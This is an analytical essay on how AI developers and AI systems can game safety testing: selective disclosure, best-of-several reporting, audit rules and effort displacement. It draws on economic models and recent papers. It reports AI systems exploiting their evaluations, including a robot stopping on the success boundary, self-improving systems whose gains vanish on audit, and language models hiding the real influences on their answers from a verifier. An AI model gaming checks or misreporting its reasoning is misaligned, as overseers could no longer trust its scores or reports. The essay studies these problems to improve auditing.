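A law could require developers to publish every test result they have. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed how such a duty can discourage testing. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 on a test, and customers value it at its score. If developers obey the law, a silent developer has run no test, so customers value its model at the average, 3. Testing would also bring the developer 3 on average, so it gains nothing by testing and loses if the test costs anything.

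Without a duty to publish, a developer in the 50% row gains from testing. If it runs the test, it can publish a 3, 4 or 5 and hide a 1 or 2, which is worth 3.43 on average. If it doesn't test, it gets 2.57, so it would pay up to 0.86 for the test. Matthews and Postlewaite conclude that when tests are cheap and publication is voluntary, customers suspect every silent seller of hiding something, so sellers end up testing and publishing everything. A duty to publish removes that suspicion, so sellers no longer have a reason to test.

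*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is more favorable to disclosure duties. A seller free to hide bad results has too much reason to test, because a test used only to select which results to show costs money without improving any product. A seller that must disclose its results still has reason to run a test that helps it improve the product. Suppose a developer that finds a score below 3 can repair the model and bring it up to 3 for free. Testing then raises the average from 3 to 3.6, and the developer would pay up to 0.6 for the test even if it had to publish the result.

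Whether a duty discourages AI developers therefore depends on the consequences of a bad result, which sometimes go well beyond reputation. The first versions of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to add safeguards or pause if a model crossed certain thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, has written that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

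Gallagher describes another case where a missing test matters. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with high capability in cybersecurity. Its safety framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) for such models. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear. Under OpenAI's reading, the company avoids a burdensome obligation as long as nobody builds a test for long-term autonomy. This gives OpenAI an incentive not to build one, though it isn't evidence that the company held the work back.

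A regulator can avoid the problem by requiring developers to run the test as well as publish the results. It then has to decide which tests matter, and it can only require tests that exist.

### When the auditor can check only one aspect

A developer can also choose which of its strengths to show. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who wants approval from a listener who can check only one aspect of the speaker's claim. Suppose a model has two safety scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an auditor should approve the model if their sum is at least 1.

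If the auditor picks one of the two scores herself and approves the model when that score is at least 0.5, she makes the wrong decision 25% of the time. If she lets the developer pick the score and requires at least two thirds, her error rate drops to about 17%. The developer will always pick its higher score, so she also learns that the other score is no higher.

This works because a high score on one aspect makes up for a low score on the other, but that is often untrue of safety. Refusing to help with cyberattacks doesn't make up for helping with biological weapons. Suppose the auditor should approve only models that score at least 0.5 on both aspects. If the developer chooses which score to report, the auditor learns almost nothing about the other aspect from a good result, and no pass mark does better than rejecting every model, which is wrong 25% of the time.

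### The best of several estimates

Selection can also happen within a single test. Suppose a developer measures how reliably its safeguards work and can defend five ways of doing it, with different prompts, graders or software. Each gives an estimate that is right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer publishes the highest, the published figure overstates the truth by about 4.7 points on average, though nobody has falsified anything. For independent estimates that follow a normal distribution, the average excess grows with the number of attempts:

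| Estimates made | Average excess of the highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points |
| 25 | 7.9 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points |

Reporting the best of several estimates has the largest effect when the true score is near the pass mark. If the true score is 3 points below it, a single estimate passes 23% of the time, but the best of five estimates passes 72% of the time.

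Five estimates from the same questions will partly share their errors, so they differ less from one another and a developer gains less by choosing among them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for five estimates drops from 4.7 to 3.3 points.

If a developer runs a test five times and publishes the best score, and the scores differed only by chance, an auditor who repeats the test will usually get a lower score, but one time in six hers will be at least as high. If the developer instead got the best score by choosing the most lenient grader, the auditor will get the same inflated score each time she uses that grader, and she will find out only by trying another.

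Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, apply the same mathematics to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that raise their test score. If such a system tries 99 changes and none makes a real difference, it will still keep 4.2 of them on average, and its score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations, although a separate test would show an average gain of zero. In Athanor, one of the projects they reviewed, researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the mean of the later ones.

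The best-known example from AI developers involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures popularity rather than safety. People vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that a few large companies could do this and withhold the scores they disliked. If the 27 had all been equally good, the winner would have scored about two standard deviations above its true level. But they surely differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real.

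LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the findings and argued that new votes after a model's release gradually reduce any advantage from a lucky early score. Shortly before the paper appeared, LMArena had to update its policies because Meta had advertised Llama 4's second-place ranking, which an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

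### Checks that follow the developer's own report

An auditor with little time will naturally start with the risks the developer describes as serious. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can teach the reporter to describe fewer risks as serious.

The reporters here are language models rather than companies. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier changes one part at a time and counts how often the answer changes. In one case, a model read about Helen's and John's job interviews and had to decide which of them was good at maths. Its answer depended partly on gender, but it rated the influence of gender at zero.

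The verifier can check only some of the ratings, and the reporter loses points based on the squared gap between a rating and the measured influence. If the verifier checks every part with a fixed probability, honest ratings are the reporter's best choice. They may no longer be if the probability of a check rises with the rating.

Suppose that changing either of two parts of the input changes the answer half the time, and that the verifier can check one part by changing it three times. Three trials give only a rough measurement, so even a reporter that honestly rates the part at 0.5 loses 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 on average. A reporter that hides both influences by rating them at zero does better, because it attracts no check and so loses nothing to measurement noise.

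Giving the reporter a bonus for each rated part that the verifier checks creates the opposite problem. The reporter then claims influence for parts that had none, because the penalty for a small false rating is smaller than the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the best possible reports for a perfectly rational reporter, using 4,000 test cases from real models:

| How the verifier picks parts to check | True ratings | Influence hidden | Influence inflated |
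|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| The same, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Regardless of the ratings | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first row looks better than it is. The share of ratings that are true in the first row, 63.1%, equals the share that are inflated in the second. This suggests that these ratings are for parts with no influence, where zero happens to be correct. If so, the reporter in the first row hid every influence there was.

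The remedy requires no additional checks. When the verifier spreads 10% of its existing checks evenly over all parts, regardless of their ratings, about 98% of the calculated ratings become true. The result also holds for two other ways of scoring the reports.

A verifier must reserve a larger share of its checks when they are less accurate, so 10% is not always enough. In the example with two parts, suppose the verifier reserves a share *α* of its one check. A silent reporter then faces a check with probability *α* and loses 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 if checked. An honest one still loses 0.083. Honesty beats complete silence only if 0.333*α* is greater than 0.083, so the verifier has to reserve more than 25%. If each check consists of ten trials instead of three, about 9% is enough. The theorem behind the remedy compares honesty only with complete silence. For reports that hide only some influences,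 Zhang and colleagues rely on their calculations.

Five real models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families chose from a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, they almost always switched between hiding everything and telling the truth, depending on the rule. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction, but the researchers treat this as weaker evidence.

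AI developers face the same incentive. A company that describes a risk at length invites questions, staff interviews and repeat tests, each of which may turn up something embarrassing even if the company has been honest. It may avoid all of this by giving the risk one reassuring sentence instead. Developers also have lawyers and years of experience with auditors, so they are probably better than the models at working out what a rule rewards.

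The size of the effect does not carry over to developers. No scoring formula penalizes a developer for each rating, and developers have other reasons to be open about risks, such as reputation and liability. No one has tried a 10% reserve on companies either. The reserve also can't help with dimensions that a contract bars the auditor from checking.

An auditor who chooses what to check by reading the system card should therefore draw some of her checks at random from a list that the developer did not write.

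### What AI developers leave out

Outsiders have measured what developers disclose much more often than what they withhold. Staufer and colleagues found large gaps in reports on frontier models, and the documentation of models that anyone can download has gaps too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded of these models on the website Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all (498) had a model card, a shorter relative of the system card, but only 376 of the 500 had fields about safety. Safety sections often gave a general warning that a model may produce harmful content but no account of how it had been tested. The amount a card disclosed was related to who developed the model, but hardly at all to the model's popularity.

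Their detailed figures come from keyword counts, so they show that a card mentions a subject but not whether the test behind it was any good. For the 124 models without safety fields, a reader can't tell whether the developer ran no tests or kept the results to itself, which is the difficulty Dye described.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party, often not the developer, had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with anyone else's. Of 181 measurements that several organisations had reported, 94 differed by more than 5%, which may reflect different settings or chance as well as flattering choices.

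Developers gave the least help to anyone who wanted to repeat a test. For 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings, such as the limit on answer length, and the developers gave none. The collection relies heavily on public benchmarks and leaderboards, so it is weak evidence about the confidential tests of dangerous abilities reported in system cards.

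Gallagher reports that Google published no new safety results for a much stronger system. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later said that Google had carried out additional evaluations, and that these confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

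Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project, which tracks breaches of AI companies' safety policies, and the inference about the new model is hers. But Google, by its own account, had safety results for the updated mode that it did not publish when it released the mode. If unravelling worked as predicted, customers would treat this silence as a bad sign, but nothing in the article suggests that they did.

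A developer can also publish a result where it is easy to miss. The introduction to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex mentioned "activating associated safeguards", but OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would not have known about this problem.

### How often a second test disagrees

Selective reporting matters less if the published scores hold up on tests that played no part in the selection. The broadest recent evidence on this comes from Chen and colleagues, who reviewed research papers rather than developers' safety reports. They covered 114 studies, posted up to 17 October 2026, of systems that improve themselves. They compared development scores, which are used to choose changes, with audit scores, which come from outside that process.

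In 24 of the 114, the researchers themselves reported gains in development that carried over to an audit only partly or not at all. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own software for coding tasks, raised its accuracy on the development tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two sets of tasks it had not used for selection. In a robotics project, the robot did not complete its task in any of 123 rounds, but the changes passed every test because it had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the tests counted as success.

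Chen and colleagues looked mainly at the 90 studies that describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and 64 of those did not report both kinds of score in a form that would reveal a disagreement. So the 24 studies do not establish a failure rate of 21%, and the true share could be higher or lower. In six of the 24, the disagreement concerned a comparison system or a rejected candidate, not the method the paper proposed.

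Many of the studies left room for selection. Of the 90 studies, 60% reported a test on tasks that had not been used to make any choices. That figure may be too high, because an AI assistant did most of the coding, and in a random sample that people also coded, the share was 45%. Another 14 studies used the same tasks both to select and to evaluate. Of all 90, 66 ran the whole process only once or didn't say how often they ran it.

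A second test can also repeat the first one's mistakes. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, an AI judge passed 72% of a model's answers before training and 94% after, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. An auditor who relies on an AI judge similar to the developer's could therefore confirm an improvement that never happened.

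### Telling omission from intent

A missing result or a changed setting doesn't prove that an AI developer hid a bad safety result on purpose. A result can be missing because nobody ran the test, the equipment failed, the details were too dangerous to publish, or the developer disliked the result. Settings can also change for ordinary reasons. If three of ten planned runs crash in the week before a launch, a team may publish the average of the other seven without intending to mislead anyone.

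To judge whether a developer left out results on purpose, an auditor would want to know whether it saw each result before deciding to drop it, and whether the omissions all point the same way. If omissions were random, an omitted result would be as likely to look better than the typical published one as worse, and the chance of ten omitted results all looking worse would be about 1 in 1,000. Even such a pattern could arise without a plan to deceive, for instance if staff look for faults only in tests with disappointing results. Readers get the same false impression either way, so a remedy that works only against deliberate concealment would miss much of the problem.

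A single score just under a limit is weak evidence of gaming. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, the company released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to it, and later released another model that had scored 49%. The 49% score is just under the limit, like many of the readings that Gujarat's auditors made up. But those auditors produced hundreds of readings, while this is one score and may be genuine.

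### Registers of planned tests and full run logs

A register of planned tests addresses the assumption that fails most often, which is that readers know what results to expect. Before testing begins, the developer files a dated plan with an outside body. The plan states which model version the developer will test, the settings, the number of runs, which run counts, and what score would change its decision. Readers who know a test was planned can then treat a missing result as bad news unless the developer explains it. Naming the run that counts also stops the developer from running a test five times and reporting only the best result.

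A developer that wants to keep its plan secret can publish only a hash of it and show the full text to the auditor, who can confirm that nobody has changed it. But someone outside the company has to see the plan. OpenAI, by contrast, registered thresholds in advance but did not share them with METR.

A developer can still game a register by trying five methods in private and registering the one that gave the best score, or by writing a plan so vague that any result fits. Plans also go out of date because developers keep changing their models until just before release, and a strict register could discourage testers from following up surprising results. A sensible rule would allow changes and extra tests but require the developer to record each one with a date and a reason.

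A full log of runs lets the auditor account for private trials. If it lists five comparable runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, she can see that the published 90 was the highest of the five and that the true score is probably closer to 85. Better still, she can ask for the average of all five, which has a standard error of 1.8 points and no upward bias. The log helps only if it is complete, which she has to check using records that the test team doesn't control.

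Logs are also long and messy, partly because a large developer starts many runs just to find faults in its software. After a bad result, the developer may be tempted to call the run a rehearsal, so it should have to label each run as a rehearsal or a real test before starting it. With both a register and a log, the auditor can ask about two short lists, one of planned tests without a published result and one of real tests that nobody had planned.

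Neither remedy makes a developer run a test it doesn't want to run. If a developer must publish the result of every test it registers, the easiest way to avoid an awkward result is to register fewer tests, which is the problem Matthews and Postlewaite described. Someone other than the developer therefore has to set a minimum list of tests.

Using a register takes very little work compared with repeating an expert exercise, yet hardly anyone seems to do it. Reuel and colleagues' records of 635 benchmarks include a field for a link to a registered plan, and the field is empty in every record. Some plans may exist without a public link, but readers who can't find a plan can't tell when a planned result is missing from the report.

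## When partial checking moves gaming to unchecked dimensions

When an auditor starts to check one dimension, a developer may put more safety work into it, and the staff and computing power for that work have to come from somewhere. If they come from a dimension that nobody checks, the model becomes safer where the auditor looks and less safe where she doesn't. This displacement argument needs four premises:

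1. The developer cares more about harm that others can observe than about harm they can't.
2. Dimensions compete for a limited safety budget.
3. The developer knows which dimensions the auditor checks.
4. The unchecked dimensions matter for the harm the model does.

The argument mostly concerns neglect, because the developer can report accurately throughout. It is weaker for misreporting. In the inspection game, a developer already gains 2 by lying about an unchecked claim, so more checks on other claims give it no new reason to lie. Checks on one claim increase lying about another only if something links the two, such as a common target. Suppose customers want an average score of 80 over two dimensions and the model deserves 70 on each. The developer needs 20 extra points in total and might add 10 to each score. If an auditor starts to check the first score, the developer can add all 20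 to the second.

### Rewards for one task and effort on another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the economics of competing tasks. One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills tested. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers, which is closer to misreporting.

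In the model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, at a private cost *C*. The principal can measure only the first task and pays a reward *α* for each unit of measured performance. For AI, the agent is the developer, the first task is safety work on a checked dimension, and *α* is the gain in sales or reputation from a higher audited score.

The agent works on the first task until the burden of one more unit of effort reaches *α*. Nobody pays for the second task, so the agent stops when one more unit would be a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a reward, so *t*₂ need not be zero.

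Suppose the agent's cost is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − *t*₁ − *t*₂. The last two terms stand for the satisfaction of doing some work, and the term before them makes the tasks compete. The agent then sets *t*₂ = 1 − ½*t*₁, so each extra unit of effort on the first task takes away half a unit from the second. If the principal values a unit of either at 1 and measures the first without error, the results are:

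| Reward | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Joint benefit after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

A reward of 1 would be best if the first task were the only one. With two tasks, a reward of 1 is no better than no reward, and the best reward is 0.5.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on each task. Let *C*₁₂ be how much a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and let *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ be how fast each task's own marginal cost rises. One more unit of *t*₁ changes *t*₂ by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, so it is worth *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ to the principal. If measurement is noisy, with variance *σ*², and the agent's aversion to risk is *r*, the principal also has to compensate the agent for an uncertain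 income. The best reward is:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

In the example, this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the unmeasured task is twice as valuable, the best reward is zero, and if it is three times as valuable, the principal should penalise measured performance. But if effort on one task makes the other easier, so that *C*₁₂ is −0.5, the best reward rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The displacement argument therefore depends on the sign of *C*₁₂.

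Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the principal should offer a fixed wage, with no reward for measured work, when effort is fully interchangeable between the tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. A homeowner may be in this position with a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care is not.

Better measurement can reduce effort on the unmeasured task and still raise the joint benefit. In the example, with *rσ*² = 1, the best reward is about 0.29 and the agent puts 0.48 units of effort into the unmeasured task. If the noise disappears, the principal raises the reward to 0.5 and that effort falls to 0.33, but the joint benefit rises from 2.10 to 2.17. This assumes that the principal sets the reward with both tasks in mind. An AI auditor usually can't do that, because customers and investors decide how much a good score is worth.

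### When the agent is an AI system

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this reasoning to AI systems, whose designers can reward only what they manage to specify. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn it into a formal model of an AI system trained on scores. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the system's work has at least two dimensions.
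- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources, such as computation.
- Tools that the system can combine create further dimensions of quality.

The first four are enough for the main result. A principal gives each dimension *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight *r*ᵢ. The system divides a fixed amount of effort, with diminishing returns on every dimension, as if the weights were:

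checked dimension: *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ

unchecked dimension: (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ

Here *λ*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the principal's own aims, drives the system. Wang and Huang's distortion index is the weight the system acts on divided by the true weight *w*ᵢ. It equals 1 − *λ* on every unchecked dimension and is higher on every checked one.

Their Proposition 1 follows from this difference. The system never puts more effort into an unchecked dimension than would be best for the principal, and normally puts in less. The principal is always worse off than under the best division of effort. Total effort is fixed, so it moves from dimensions with a low index to those with a high one.

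The principal's loss from this varies widely. Suppose two dimensions are equally important with *w* = 1, the evaluation covers one of them, and quality grows with the square root of effort. Effort is then proportional to the square of the weight the system acts on.

| *λ* | *r* on the checked dimension | Distortion indices | Share of effort, checked and unchecked | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
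| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 99% and 1% | 23% |

The first row is also a counterexample to one of the paper's corollaries, that a checked dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. Here the index is 0.75, yet the dimension gets 69% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. When total effort is fixed, whether a dimension gets too little depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

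Wang and Huang's second proposition uses the axiom about tools. If an AI system has *T* tools and a share *a* of all pairs interact, there are at least *T* + *aT*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions. Suppose 40% of pairs interact, each adding one dimension, and evaluators can cover two dimensions per tool. They then cover 20 of 28 dimensions (71%) with 10 tools, but only 100 of 540 (19%) with 50. As tools are added, coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. However, this counts every interaction as a separate dimension, and many may be harmless.

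The most important difference between an AI developer and this AI system is that a company can enlarge its safety budget. The axiom requires only that resources be finite, but the proof holds the total fixed. Wang and Huang also propose to estimate *λ* by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, and to calculate *r* from the reward model that scores it, but nobody can rerun a company without its auditors to make that comparison. A developer can also misreport or bargain over the scope of the audit, so coverage partly depends on its own choices. Wang and Huang only conjecture what happens once an agent can weaken its own evaluation.

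Proposition 1 compares the agent's behaviour with an ideal, so it also doesn't show that adding a check makes the outcome worse. Suppose three dimensions are equally important, with *λ* = 0.9 and *r* = 1 for each checked one. Checking two dimensions instead of one lowers the share of effort on the last unchecked dimension from 1.0% to 0.5%, but raises total quality by 25%.

### Two dimensions and one budget

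*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI developer directly. The auditor in the model uses differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to answers so that nobody can infer individual records. She has a limited privacy budget, and the more of it she allocates to a dimension, the less noisy her measurement of that dimension is. Differential privacy is common in official statistics, but its use in auditing AI harms is still only a proposal.

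The auditor announces an audit probability for each dimension and divides her privacy budget among them, which determines her detection power on each. The product of the two is the dimension's exposure, *η*. (Strictly, detection power is a rescaled score in this model, not a literal probability.) The developer sees the plan and decides how much safety effort, *m*, to put into each dimension. In the functional forms that Burnat and Davidson use for their examples, each dimension starts with a harm of 1, effort reduces it to *e*⁻ᵐ, and the effort costs *m*²/2. With two dimensions the developer minimises:

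*η*₁*e*^(−*m*₁) + *η*₂*e*^(−*m*₂) + *m*₁²/2 + *m*₂²/2

It also can't spend more than a fixed budget. The harm it expects nobody to expose doesn't count.

Suppose both dimensions have an exposure of 0.2. One more unit of effort reduces exposed harm by 0.2*e*⁻ᵐ and costs *m*, so the developer stops when the reduction equals the cost, at *m* = 0.169. It spends 0.0285 in total, and the remaining harm is 0.845 on each dimension, or 1.69 altogether. Then checks on dimension 1 become cheaper, and the auditor raises that dimension's exposure to 0.8 while dimension 2 stays at 0.2.

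If the developer can put in as much effort as it likes, it solves 0.8*e*⁻ᵐ = *m* for dimension 1 and raises effort there to 0.490. Its calculation for dimension 2 does not change, so effort there stays at 0.169. Total harm falls to 1.46.

If the budget stays at 0.0285, the developer can no longer treat the dimensions separately. Every unit of spending on one is unavailable for the other, so it compares them through a common price *p*:

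0.8*e*^(−*m*₁) = *p* × *m*₁ and 0.2*e*^(−*m*₂) = *p* × *m*₂

Together with the budget, *m*₁² + *m*₂² = 0.0571, this gives *p* = 2.78, an effort of 0.229 on dimension 1 and only 0.067 on dimension 2. Harm falls by 0.049 on dimension 1 but rises by 0.090 on dimension 2, so the total increases to 1.73. Budgets between these extremes give:

| Case | Effort on 1 | Effort on 2 | Harm on 1 | Harm on 2 | Total harm |
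|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.169 | 0.169 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 1.69 |
| Same budget | 0.229 | 0.067 | 0.795 | 0.935 | 1.73 |
| Budget up 36% | 0.266 | 0.080 | 0.766 | 0.923 | 1.69 |
| Budget doubled | 0.322 | 0.101 | 0.724 | 0.904 | 1.63 |
| No binding limit | 0.490 | 0.169 | 0.613 | 0.845 | 1.46 |

The developer would need 4.7 times its previous budget to avoid taking any effort from dimension 2, but the budget has to grow by only a little more than a third for total harm to fall.

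The sign depends partly on where extra spending reduces harm most. Before the change, a small increase in spending on either dimension would have reduced harm at a rate of 5 per unit spent. After it, with the same budget, the rate is 3.5 on dimension 1 and 13.9 on dimension 2, so the developer has moved money away from the dimension where it would reduce harm more. This would happen with other cost functions too. When exposures are equal, the harm the developer cares about is proportional to total harm, so the developer already divides a fixed budget in the way that minimises total harm. Shifting money towards either dimension then increases total harm.

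If exposures start unequal, shifting effort can reduce total harm. Suppose exposure is 0.1 on dimension 1 and 0.4 on dimension 2, and the auditor raises the first to 0.4. With the budget fixed at its initial spending, harm on dimension 2 rises from 0.743 to 0.803, but total harm falls from 1.66 to 1.61. The result also depends on how important each dimension is. In the case with the same budget, the change would reduce total harm if a unit of harm on dimension 1 counted more than 1.83 times as much as one on dimension 2.

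This is consistent with the proof by Das, Yu and Zhang that cheaper checks can't hurt an auditor who commits to the best plan. An auditor who foresaw the shift and counted both dimensions would leave exposure on dimension 1 at 0.2 and keep the savings. The damage comes from using the cheaper checks wherever they are available.

### What the auditor counts as success

Burnat and Davidson judge an audit by the harm it misses. They multiply the remaining harm on each dimension by that dimension's importance and by 1 − *η*, the undetected share, then sum the results. In the two-dimension example with the same budget, undetected harm falls from 1.35 to 0.91 while total harm rises from 1.69 to 1.73. If somebody repairs whatever the auditor finds before the model's release, undetected harm is the right measure and the extra checks have helped. If the auditor only writes a report, users face the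 total harm, which has risen.

The paper's own example has three dimensions, and harm on the first counts three times as much as harm on each of the others. The auditor can treat all three alike or concentrate on the first:

| | Equal plan | Concentrated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Audit probabilities | 1/3 each | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Privacy budget | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Developer's effort | 0.177 on each | 0.375, 0.049, 0.049 |
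| Remaining harm | 0.838 on each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Total harm, weighted | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Undetected harm, weighted | 3.31 | 2.74 |

Undetected harm drops by 17%. Effort on the two less important dimensions also drops, because the auditor has shifted her attention away from them. A shortage of money doesn't explain the drop, since the developer spends only 0.047 of its budget of 1.5 under the equal plan and 0.073 under the concentrated one.

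The result depends on the weights being right. Unweighted, total harm rises from 2.51 to 2.59, so the concentrated plan would increase harm if the three dimensions were equally important. With the given weights, harm would still fall, to 4.15, even if the developer could spend no more than under the equal plan.

### The theorem and the allocation method

Theorem 3.2 in the paper gives conditions under which a developer that responds to the audit leaves more undetected harm than one that ignores it. In the current version they are narrow:

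- There are two dimensions with the same initial harm, and harm and costs take the forms used above.
- Exposure is higher on dimension 1 than on dimension 2, but neither zero nor complete on either.
- The developer puts some effort into both dimensions and spends its whole budget.
- After multiplying by importance and by the share the audit misses, harm on dimension 2 counts at least as much as harm on dimension 1.

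In the example, the strategic developer leaves 0.907 in undetected harm, compared with 0.845 for a developer that spends the same budget but splits its effort equally. Because returns diminish, the strategic developer adds more harm on dimension 2 than it removes on dimension 1, and the audit misses more of the added harm. If harm on dimension 1 were more than about 7.3 times as important, the strategic developer would leave less undetected harm.

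The theorem compares two developers under the same audit, so it doesn't show that extra checks make matters worse. In May 2026, Burnat and Davidson claimed a much broader version and wrote that its conclusion had held in all 1,600 cases they tested by computer. They narrowed the claim after a counterexample showed that their simulations had evidently missed cases where the broader version fails.

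They also prove that an auditor should not always divide her attention in proportion to the initial harm. In their counterexample, two equally important dimensions start with the same harm, so a proportional plan gives each the same privacy budget. At first, the budget improves her view of dimension 1 twice as fast as her view of dimension 2, but once she has used one unit on each, adding more to dimension 1 reveals little. She does better by moving some of the budget to dimension 2, although the gain is small. Moving a tenth of a unit reduces undetected harm from 0.948 to 0.944. The example doesn't show that auditing in proportion to harm is usually a bad approximation.

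Burnat and Davidson propose an algorithm, Strategic Private Audit Design, to find better plans. It starts with a plan and calculates how the developer would respond. It then tries small changes to every audit probability and privacy budget, moves the plan in the direction that reduces undetected harm, and repeats. Because this can end at a plan that is better only than similar plans, the algorithm also restarts from several random plans.

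In simulations, the algorithm's plans left 5–14% less undetected harm than treating all dimensions equally when the dimensions were equally important, and 20–44% less when they were not. Part of the larger gain comes from giving more attention to important dimensions. Compared with a plan that divided attention in proportion to importance, the algorithm's plans left 13–20% less undetected harm. At the tightest privacy budget, the plans performed about equally well.

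All these figures come from simulated developers whose costs the auditor knows exactly. They also provide little evidence about how dimensions compete for a shared budget, because the budget never limits what the developer does. With the cost function *m*²/2, a developer in these simulations would never want to spend more than about 0.18 per dimension on average, and the smallest budget allows 0.5. Each dimension therefore gets the effort that its own exposure justifies. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that nobody has tested whether real developers respond to announced audits in this way.

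### How well the premises fit AI developers

The first premise, that developers care mainly about observed harm, is too strong if it means that they ignore the rest. Staff may care about safety for its own sake, and harm that auditors miss before release can still lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. The two-dimension example can include this by having the developer also count half of all harm, exposed or not. With the budget fixed at its initial spending, the same rise in exposure then cuts effort on dimension 2 by 23% instead of 60%, and total harm rises by 0.018 instead of 0.041. Concern for unobserved harm weakens displacement but doesn't remove it, because a better audited score still brings an extra benefit.

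The direction of the effect depends most on whether checked and unchecked work compete for the same budget, which is also the least certain premise. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company that expects independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier in development. They add that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. These fixes show that the companies did extra work, but not whether they hired people to do it or moved them from other work. Nobody has published the figures that would settle this for an AI developer.

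How much auditing some tests draws effort away from others probably depends on the time available. A company can't hire and train a new team two weeks before a release, so an urgent request from an auditor is likely to displace other work. Given a year, it can expand its staff. Specialisation also limits the shift, since a biologist can't easily take over a cybersecurity test, although computing power and managers' attention can move quickly. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer whose teams have separate staff and protected budgets would have fewer resources to move from unaudited tests to audited ones.

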